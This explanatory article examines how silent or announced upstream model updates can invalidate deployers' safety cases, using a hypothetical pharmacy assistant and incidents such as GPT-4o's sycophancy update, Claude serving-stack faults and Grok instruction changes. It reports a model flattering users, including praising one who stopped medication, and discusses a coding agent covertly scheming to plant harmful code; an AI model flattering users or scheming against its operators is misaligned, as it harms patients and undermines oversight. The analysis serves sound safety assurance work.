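# How upstream model updates can invalidate deployers' safety arguments

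## What does a deployer's safety argument assume about the model?

An upstream model update is a change that one company makes to an AI model while other organisations are running products on it. A hospital that wants an AI feature, for example, can send each user's message to a model that another company trained and operates, and show the user the reply, instead of training its own model. The model provider is the company that trains or serves the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs the product and is responsible for its safety.

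Before release, the deployer tests the product and uses the results to argue that it is safe enough to use. The provider can then change the model, or the software around it, whenever it chooses. The product keeps working, often under the same model name, but the earlier test results may no longer count as evidence about it, depending on what the deployer assumed about the model.

### Claims, argument and evidence

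Engineers in hazardous industries call such an argument a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The case therefore covers only that system, application and environment, and anyone who wants to use the system for another job needs a new argument.

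*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them later, some after disasters. The inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, led to safety-case rules for offshore installations. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which covers British military aircraft, recounts this history and places the onus on the operator, "who understands the system". A deployer of someone else's model has the same onus but understands only part of the system.

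Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as that a certain brake stops a train within 800 metres. Evidence, such as test results or field records, establishes facts that bear on the claim. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues fault one published framework for AI for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument to connect them.

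The argument in the train example assumes that the brake in service is the same as the brake on the test track, a premise so obvious that nobody dwells on it. Engineers keep it true by freezing the configuration, which means they test a fixed design and allow no change to it without reopening the safety case. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. In traditional engineering, the same input produces the same output, and the justification largely holds until the next design change. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), this practice presupposes a fairly stable artefact, a fairly stable body of evidence, and a managed process of change.

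Freezing a system does not rule out changing it later. A safety case covers the system from design to decommissioning, and the Ministry of Defence lets a project reuse older data if the contractor demonstrates that the data apply to the updated system. Where one system relies on another, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests arguing that System A (here, the deployer's system) is safe given that System B (the model) is in a certain configuration, and recording that condition as an assumption.

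### Who controls what when the model is hosted

Other industries already divide safety work between organisations. In commercial aviation, the aircraft's manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make the safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this is workable because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood context. English health care is a closer parallel. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer of a health IT system assesses its clinical risks under one standard (DCB0129), and the organisation that deploys it assesses the risks of its own setting under another (DCB0160). The deploying organisation may ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists any precautions the manufacturer has left to it.

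The deployer of a hosted model decides which model name to call, what instructions and reference documents to send with the user's message, what its own code does with the reply, and which staff support the product. The provider controls the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine its responses. It also controls the serving stack, meaning everything it runs between those weights and the user. Sometimes a third company hosts models developed by others and adds its own settings.

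Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that can happen on the far side of this line into three layers.

The *model* layer is the weights. A provider can train them further, replace them with those of a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one (distillation), or store them at lower numerical precision to save computing power (quantisation). Abraham and Bucknall found that one host served a set of published OpenAI weights in a stated compressed format, while another served the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

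Changes at the *system* layer leave the model's weights unchanged. The provider may rewrite the hidden instructions it places before the user's text, or retune a safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks or flags messages. It may also change which of several models answers a request (routing), which tools and documents the model can use, or how much computation is allowed for each answer.

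The *surface* layer is the point of access. A model offered under the same name can behave differently in the provider's own chatbot than through its API, the connection other companies' software uses to call the model. Its behavior can also vary between hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. A deployer who tries out questions in the chatbot and then builds on the API has therefore not tested the system they ship.

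A silent update is a change to a served AI system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a named version and date. This includes an undisclosed adjustment to a classifier that leaves the model's weights unchanged, but excludes a new release with a version number and public documentation, however large the change. Providers have more than once changed the system served under a fixed model name. Either kind of change can invalidate a safety argument, but the deployer knows to recheck the argument only if the change is announced.

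### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

A hypothetical pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about medication. The pharmacy's software sends each message to a hosted model, along with the pharmacy's instructions and the relevant patient leaflets. If a message describes something urgent, such as an overdose or a swelling throat, the model is supposed to reply with an agreed code word. When the software detects that word, it passes the conversation to a pharmacist. Otherwise, it shows the patient the model's answer.

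The pharmacy's safety case makes two claims about this product.

- **Claim A:** the assistant misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000. Pharmacists wrote 3,000 urgent test messages and the assistant missed none of them, which is just enough to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence.
- **Claim B:** routine answers are accurate. In 3,000 routine tests the pharmacists found 120 errors, a rate of 4 per cent. They read all 120, judged most of them to be harmless omissions, and accepted the rate.

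Written out in full, the reasoning behind Claim A runs like this:

1. The test messages resemble the urgent messages that patients send.
2. The assistant missed none of the 3,000.
3. The assistant in service treats such messages as the assistant in the tests did.
4. So the assistant in service misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The pharmacy's file would probably contain a lot about how the pharmacists chose the messages and scored the replies, but it might well contain nothing about the premise that the assistant in service behaves like the one in the tests. That premise consists of several assumptions about things the pharmacy does not control, and Claim B depends on most of them too.

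| What the argument assumes | Claim | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, and their precision, are those that produced the test results | A and B | The provider trains the model further or compresses it |
| Every message goes to the same model | A and B | A new router sends short messages to a cheaper model |
| Messages about overdoses reach the model at all | A | A stricter classifier blocks them and returns a polite refusal |
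| The model gives the code word exactly | A | A new version writes a sentence of warning instead |
| No hidden instruction cuts across the pharmacy's own | A and B | The provider tells the model to offer first-aid advice itself |
| The model keeps to the leaflets it receives | B | Retraining makes it rely more on what it remembers |
| The errors stay of the same kind | B | A new version also makes 120 errors, but more of them are wrong doses |
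| False alarms stay rare enough for one pharmacist to handle | A | A more cautious version flags every third question |

Several of these failures do not depend on how well the model understands medicine. A provider might reasonably tighten its filter on messages that mention self-harm, and a patient who writes that she has taken thirty tablets may then receive a refusal. The pharmacy's software finds no code word in the refusal and treats it as an ordinary answer. The model's weights have not changed, and the filter stopped the message before it reached the model. A more cautious model would also cause problems, because it would fill the pharmacist's queue with routine questions even though it would do better on Claim A's test.

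Published safety cases can be vague about what they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined the safety case Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They recommended that developers state the boundary of the system and list the changes that would invalidate the case.

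### Unsupported does not mean unsafe

Suppose the provider now updates the model. The test messages still resemble what patients write, and the tested assistant still missed none of the 3,000. But the evidence no longer supports the premise that the assistant in service behaves like the tested one, and without that premise the conclusion does not follow. The reviewers of DeepMind's case say of evaluations in general that, without controlled changes and repeat testing, evidence for one version gives "no guarantee" for the next.

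The update leaves the pharmacy's safety argument unsupported, but that does not mean the assistant is unsafe. Whether it is unsafe depends on what happens to patients. Its true miss rate might now be 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100, and the pharmacy's test file would look the same in either case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for robots and vehicles, where a shift in operating data may invalidate the measurements behind a safety threshold without necessarily making operation unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's case likewise offered their counter-arguments to show that the case did not justify its conclusion, not to predict severe harm.

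The gap between the two matters because it can last a long time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states, "A deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure". If the pharmacy receives 20 urgent messages a week and the miss rate has risen to 1 in 100, ten times the limit in Claim A, it should expect about one miss every five weeks. The pharmacy might never hear of a miss, because the patient will have received a fluent reply and closed the page.

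Evidence gathered before an update can still count after it. Lee and colleagues describe a recognised form of inductive reasoning in which a new model version is inferred to be safe because its predecessors ran safely for over a year and it matches or beats them on safety benchmarks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* says that an update that keeps to the agreed interface may need only local checks. But somebody has to argue that the old evidence still applies, and general benchmarks are weak support for that argument in the pharmacy's case, since a provider's benchmarks are unlikely to test for the pharmacy's code word. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise warns against deploying an update merely because its average benchmark score went up.

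### Arguing for safety without control of the model

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured argument. They list "model updates outside system owner control" among the reasons the classical approach fails for AI. Applications often depend on proprietary models that third parties maintain, they write, so the application's owner cannot count on freezing the configuration it assessed.

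A model update could undermine the safety argument for a government pilot that replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier tenders with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, against 3.0 per cent for two humans. The authors concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, but did not specify a model version in that claim. Because the margin is only 0.2 percentage points, a small shift in how the model scores tenders would reverse the comparison, although the inconsistency rate would still be well below the authors' separate limit of 5 per cent.

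One proposed standard argument for systems that keep changing has the top claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The evidence for this claim is a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, live safety indicators that stay within limits fixed in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case. This is sensible for an organisation that makes its own updates. But a deployer using a hosted model does not run the change procedure, and if the provider doesn't announce an update, the deployer does not know that it needs to make the argument.

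*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for a fictional deployer, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants the product team to use a Gemini 2.5-based coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits software. The paper examines the danger of scheming in depth: the agent might covertly pursue aims that RobotCorp does not share and plant harmful code in a robot.

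They first tried to build on DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, but it did not transfer. The case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of its own operations, which a customer does not receive with the model. DeepMind had also not put a figure on "severe harm". The external reviewers took it to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million that RobotCorp was prepared to tolerate. Objections that DeepMind and the reviewers had raised were still unresolved.

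So the team placed the Gemini agent, as supplied, outside what the case covers, along with the internet and the legal environment. In their words, "RobotCorp assures the configured instance, and not the model". The instance is a combination of model version, scaffold (the software that turns the model into an agent) and permissions. The top claim is that this instance has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Moving from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6 would change the instance, so the agent could no longer merge code into the product and could only propose changes until RobotCorp had validated it again.

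Part of the protection does not depend on the model. The robots are to have hard physical limits that no code can override, so evidence about those limits would remain valid after any model update. The pharmacy could similarly use a plain word search in its own software to send every message containing "overdose" to a pharmacist, whatever the model replies.

RobotCorp's case is a sketch and does not yet show that such an argument can succeed. Most of the evidence for the checks on the agent's code is marked "to be gathered", including the record of configuration changes and revalidation. The team also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. Barrett and colleagues conclude that AI developers should supply customers with safety cases for the model as a component, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do.

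The revalidation rule also misses some changes. If the provider introduces a new classifier, router or hidden instruction, the model version, RobotCorp's scaffold and the agent's permissions all stay the same, so the rule would not require revalidation. The same is true if the provider serves new weights under an old version name.

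## What has changed under an unchanged model name?

Sometimes a provider openly moves a name from one model to the next. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the API name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that it used this name for several successive versions of the model. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its changelog, so deployers who read it could know about them.

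The cases below are harder for a deployer to deal with, because in some the provider announced little or nothing, and in others it did not know it had changed anything. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the providers' accounts.

### Retraining: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

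OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

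OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision. This matters to deployers who are told that an update has passed the provider's tests, because these tests missed a problem that was plain within a weekend of ordinary use.

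On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the chatbot's hidden instructions to reduce the update's effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Anyone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT over those days could have been using the old version, the new one, the new one with altered instructions, and then the old one again. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes contained too little information.

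OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT and does not mention the API, so the pharmacy might have escaped. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the same change had reached the API, Claim B (accurate routine answers) would have been the first at risk. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* (2025), an article on research by the Future Society, repeats an example from CNN in which a user said they had stopped their medication and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Errors like that could replace harmless omissions without raising the pharmacy's error rate. Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed) would also be at risk, because some patients play down their symptoms. For example, a man might write that his throat feels tight but that it is surely only nerves, which invites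 the model to agree with him.

### Faults in the serving stack: Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack unintentionally changed the output of its Claude models. The faults overlapped, which made each one harder to find. Anthropic describes them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

The first was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version that accepted much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made this much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault hit 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. Because the routing was "sticky", follow-up messages were likely to go to the same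 wrong server.

The second fault, from 25 August, was a misconfiguration of some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese script turned up in English answers and syntax errors in code.

The third was a compiler fault. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It calculates a probability for each candidate for the next token, and the server picks from among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most likely candidates. Its engineers had added a workaround for a related bug in December 2024, and they removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips. Without the workaround, the approximate method sometimes dropped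 the most probable token, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, alongside the chatbot and the coding tool. A deployer's exposure depended on where it bought the model. The routing fault peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's hosting service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. The other two faults did not affect either service.

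Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing fault began. Its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them to a routine load-balancing change.

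The second and third faults directly threaten the pharmacy's Claim A. A code word with a stray Thai character would not match the one the pharmacy's software looks for. The compiler fault is worse because it could remove the most probable token. When a message is clearly urgent, that token should be the code word, since a well-behaved model would give it a probability close to 1.

The routing fault could break a strict claim even when it affected only a small share of traffic. Suppose the assistant misses no urgent messages when the routing works. If 0.8 per cent of messages are misrouted, the overall miss rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 once the wrong servers miss more than one in eight of the urgent messages they receive. If 16 per cent are misrouted, that threshold falls to one in 160. Because the routing was sticky, a patient who rephrased the question would probably have reached the same wrong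 server again.

Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That matters for trust in the company, but a deployer's safety argument fails in the same way whether or not the provider meant to change the system.

### Changed instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the bot's instructions that morning without authorisation, and promised to start publishing them.

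The July incident began late on the 7th, when xAI changed code upstream of the Grok bot. The change brought back old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Grok then produced antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning, and the change was live for about 16 hours. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

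Both faults were in the instructions for the bot on X, which a company calling Grok through the API would not have received. But a similar change to an API's hidden instructions could affect the pharmacy. A seemingly harmless instruction to match the user's tone could undermine Claim A, because if a patient mentioned an overdose calmly, the model might answer just as calmly and omit the code word. Any instruction that competed with the pharmacy's direction to keep to the leaflets could undermine Claim B.

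### Changes around the model: Claude Code in spring 2026

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code. In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

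- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. High effort had caused pauses so long that the program seemed to freeze. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, and it explained the change to users in the product. It went back to the higher setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning, once, from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and the agent carried on with less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
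- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, included one on which scores fell by 3 per cent, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. InfoQ (2026) notes that many of the staff were running a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo, a user, had published an analysis of 6,852 of the tool's session files. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the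 symptoms match closely.

Anthropic said that the API was unaffected. But the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build their own agents, was affected, so some deployers received these changes. If the pharmacy had used such a toolkit, the word limit would have put Claim B at risk, because a shortened answer about a medicine can leave out the warning.

| Change | Time in service | Did it reach deployers? | Claim most at risk |
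|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retraining | About 5 days | OpenAI describes ChatGPT only | B |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 30 days to the first fix | Yes, through the API | A and B |
| Claude, corrupted output | Up to 8 days | Yes, through the API | A |
| Claude, compiler fault | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | Yes, through the API | A |
| Grok, unauthorised instructions | Under a day | No | A and B |
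| Grok, old instructions restored | 16 hours | No | A and B |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 34 days | Through the SDK only | B |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Through the SDK only | B |
| Claude Code, word limit | 4 days | Through the SDK only | B |

How long a change lasted seems to have depended a good deal on how visible it was. Antisemitic posts on a public network drew attention within hours, while a fault that sent fewer than 1 request in 100 to the wrong server lasted a month. Detection also depended heavily on users' complaints, particularly at Anthropic, which credited users who posted specific, reproducible examples. Programmers can supply such examples because they see when code fails, but the pharmacy's patients mostly could not supply them.

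### Measurements from outside

Post-mortems exist only where a provider investigated and chose to publish, so researchers have also tested hosted models from outside by sending them the same questions on different dates.

The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI served in March and June 2023. The share of GPT-4's code answers that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite this drop as evidence of silent change in *Test Before You Deploy*. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, which Zhang (2026) cites in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about reviews of AI in mental health care.

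Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that such results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks that make it display neatly on a web page. The test ran each answer unedited, so the marks caused an error. With the marks removed, the code was no worse than before.

The objection is sound if the question is whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but it is less reassuring to a deployer whose software, like the pharmacy's, depends on the exact form of the reply.

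The study is also weaker evidence about fixed versions than people often suppose. Chishti and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy on prime numbers as happening without any version change, whereas Zhang attributes it to two separately named snapshots. Both descriptions can be right, because customers who called the alias "gpt-4" would have seen no change of name when OpenAI moved it from one snapshot to the next, while those who called the March snapshot by its own name would have stayed on it.

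*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a more recent study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, first examined the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. The researchers checked whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers actually reach. This would require the documents to name the exact version evaluated, the API to show which version was answering, and the provider to explain when a change in behaviour leads it to test again or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

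The researchers then ran four small probes of live systems:

1. One looked at replies that steer the user away from a risky request without refusing it. A test that only counts refusals would miss a shift towards such replies.
2. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model.
3. A third compared languages within a single deployment. Differences of this kind need no update at all. If the pharmacists wrote their test messages in English, the results may not hold for a patient who writes in Polish.
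4. The last repeated deterministic tests, which are meant to take chance out of the answers, over 30 days.

Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. The researchers could not say why. No provider publicly links its running system to a particular evaluated version, so an outsider cannot tell whether a different answer on day 20 comes from new weights, a retuned filter, another router or altered hidden instructions. Each cause would require a different repair to the pharmacy's argument.

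In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, Wiese (2026) put 240 fixed questions to three hosted models every week for ten weeks and had people score the answers without knowing which model had written them. One model stayed stable, one improved steadily, and one became clearly less accurate around the middle of the study. The third model also became less consistent in which sensitive questions it would answer. Its agreement with its own earlier decisions fell from 0.91 to 0.75, then recovered to 0.88. Wiese does not name the services, and he treats any explanation of the decline as speculation.

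### The same dated snapshot, a year apart

The most careful recent measurement concerns bias. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to act as an investor, read a pitch for a language-learning product and a short profile of the founder, and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini made 5,400 such requests on 14 September 2025 and another 5,400 exactly a year later, using byte-identical prompts. Both times the requests named the same dated snapshot, which is supposed to identify one fixed release.

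In both years the model gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium shrank from €16,950 to €12,966. A premium for founders with French names, clear in 2025, disappeared. Across all nine measured effects, a difference this large between the two years would arise by chance about 5 times in 1,000. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second round, the elite premium had barely changed.

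No single effect remained statistically significant under the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names and the number of comparisons, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern. The 2025 responses were also saved without the label showing which model had served them, so the evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the program Facchini used to collect them. The cause of the change is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it served the snapshot, or something else may have answered under the snapshot's name.

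Even so, the finding is relevant to how long a deployer can rely on a test. Facchini notes that New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. The pattern of bias changed over that same interval, even though the model's name and the prompts stayed the same.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often model updates invalidate a deployer's test results. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports an analysis of 143 changelogs that five large developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. Of the updates, 61.1 per cent were judged to be capable of increasing systemic risk and 4.8 per cent to concentrate on safety and security. But the analysis covers only announced changes, and the riskier group includes some that need not alter the model's answers, such as launching an app on a new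 kind of phone. The count therefore shows that providers change their products often, but it provides little evidence of how often test results stop holding.

Direct tests have produced mixed results. *AI in respiratory care* asked each of six chatbots 60 yes-or-no questions a day for a week and found no significant change in any of them. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* found that GPT-4's accuracy at classifying patients' outcomes differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, a period in which OpenAI released several versions under that name. Some of the more striking reports have little evidence behind them. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change, but their repeated runs also gave different results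 for identical prompts. In *The name is not the model* (2026), a small test published on a web forum, one dated Gemini snapshot accessed through an intermediary refused harmful requests at widely varying rates over twelve days.

Facchini's repeat runs are perhaps the best indication of how common and how large these changes are. Facchini tested six models in September 2026 and again five weeks later. Three showed no change that survived correction for multiple testing. Google had replaced a fourth with a newer version. A fifth, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had clearly changed under the same name and settings, and its premium for elite universities had grown by about a quarter.

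The sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium appeared to halve. Facchini does not count this as an update, because the premium had changed by almost as much between the first and second halves of a single run in September. A deployer who tested that model only once would have had a poor estimate of its behaviour even if OpenAI never updated it.

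## Does pinning a model version keep the argument valid?

The obvious defence against such changes is version pinning. The deployer calls a specific snapshot by name instead of using an alias, which the provider can later point to a different snapshot. Pinning supports the parts of a safety argument that depend on the model's weights, but it does much less for the parts that depend on the software around the model.

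### How a request reaches a model

Each request to a hosted model includes a short piece of text that names the model. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The pharmacy's software sends a patient's message together with a name, say claude-sonnet-4-5.
2. The provider looks up the name. A snapshot's name should always lead to the same release. An alias leads to whichever snapshot the provider has currently assigned to it, in this case the newest dated one, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.
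3. The serving stack picks a server that runs the snapshot, applies any filters and hidden instructions, and generates the reply.
4. The reply comes back with a label naming the model. The customer has to take this label on trust, as Abraham and Bucknall point out.

Pinning controls only the second step.

### Fixed names and moving names

A deployer cannot tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, models before the 4.6 generation have a dated identifier and a shorter alias, such as claude-sonnet-4-5. From the 4.6 generation onwards, the undated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is itself the snapshot.

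Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has further aliases, and the version each one selects depends on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists "opus" as Opus 5.5 on the company's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry. One update to the tool also removed some users' pins. If users who connected directly to Anthropic had saved claude-fable-5 in their personal settings, the tool replaced it with the alias "fable", which now usually selects Fable 5.1. The tool showed a notice once, and it did not change the same entry in project files or administrators' settings.

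OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to pin model versions and run their own evaluations. OpenAI has often used an undated name as an alias for dated snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 the company pointed gpt-realtime-mini to a December snapshot and gave the dated name customers could use to stay on the October one. But for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated gpt-6-astra. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI will keep that name fixed to one snapshot, as Anthropic promises to do, or point it to another later.

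Google makes a weaker promise, that stable models "usually don't change". It points its "latest" names to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Even a stable name can end up pointing to a different model once Google replaces the original. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing gemini-3.7-flash, Google announced that requests for it now went automatically to gemini-3.8-flash. A pharmacy that had followed Google's advice to use a specific stable model would have been running a model it had not tested, even though its code had not changed.

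Cloud hosts add settings of their own. On Microsoft's Azure, a customer creates a deployment and gives it a model version and an upgrade policy. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three policies for standard deployments:

- The deployment moves to a new default version within two weeks of Microsoft designating it. Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' warning of the designation.
- The deployment stays on its version until that version retires, then moves to the current default.
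- The deployment never moves, and stops working when its version retires.

A customer who sets no policy gets the second, so the pharmacy could select a specific version, believe it had pinned the model, and still receive a different one on the retirement date. The third policy suits Claim A (fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 missed) better, because the pharmacy's software can detect an error and pass the conversation to a pharmacist. None of these policies protects deployments of preview models, which Microsoft always upgrades and advises against using in production.

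On Amazon Bedrock, part of the model name can control location instead of version. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the basic name as openai.gpt-6-astra. Adding the prefix "us." or "global." allows Amazon to process the request in more than one region. The model is nominally the same, but more servers can handle the request, and they all have to be set up correctly.

### Ten releases under one name

Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat. Customers did not need to change their code for any of them. In DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the releases run from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025, an average of one every nine weeks, but V3-0324 stayed in service for five months and V3.1-Terminus for one week. Some releases revised the existing model, while others, such as V3 on 26 December 2024, introduced a new generation.

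Several of these changes would probably have helped the pharmacy. DeepSeek reported that the first release raised the share of answers in valid JSON, a strict data format, from 78 to 85 per cent on an internal test. A model that follows formats more reliably is also more likely to give the code word exactly, but the JSON score does not measure how often the model omits it.

To keep its evidence current, the pharmacy would have had to repeat all 6,000 tests nine times after the first round, once with only a week before the next release. If it had tested only once, in May 2024, it would have ended up defending a product running on V3.2 with results from V2-0517.

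DeepSeek switched the name to another model again in April 2026, this time V4-Flash, and said it would discontinue the name in July. The replacement names include version numbers, but DeepSeek has changed the models behind them too. On 31 July it put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash, and in September it temporarily routed that name to V4.1 Flash. A deployer therefore needs the provider's written promise that the model behind a name won't change. Abraham and Bucknall found that only five of nine developers documented a name that customers could pin.

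### What Anthropic's promise covers

Anthropic makes an unusually explicit promise that, for the 4.6 generation and later, it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID and gives any updated version a new one. But the promise excludes the serving infrastructure, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token of the reply. Anthropic says that infrastructure changes occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior", and that they are the most likely cause if a customer notices a stable model behaving differently.

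The promise covers some of the pharmacy's assumptions and leaves others open.

| What the argument assumes | With a pinned Claude model |
|---|---|
| The weights and their precision stay the same | Secured for the weights, and for the precision if "configuration" includes it |
| Every message goes to the same model | Open, because the router can change |
| Messages about overdoses reach the model | Open, because the safety classifiers can change |
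| The model gives the code word exactly | Partly secured: retraining cannot affect it, but new sampling logic can |
| No hidden instruction cuts across the pharmacy's own | Unclear, because Anthropic does not define "configuration" |
| The model keeps to the leaflets, makes the same kinds of error and raises few false alarms | Largely secured, because these depend mostly on the weights |

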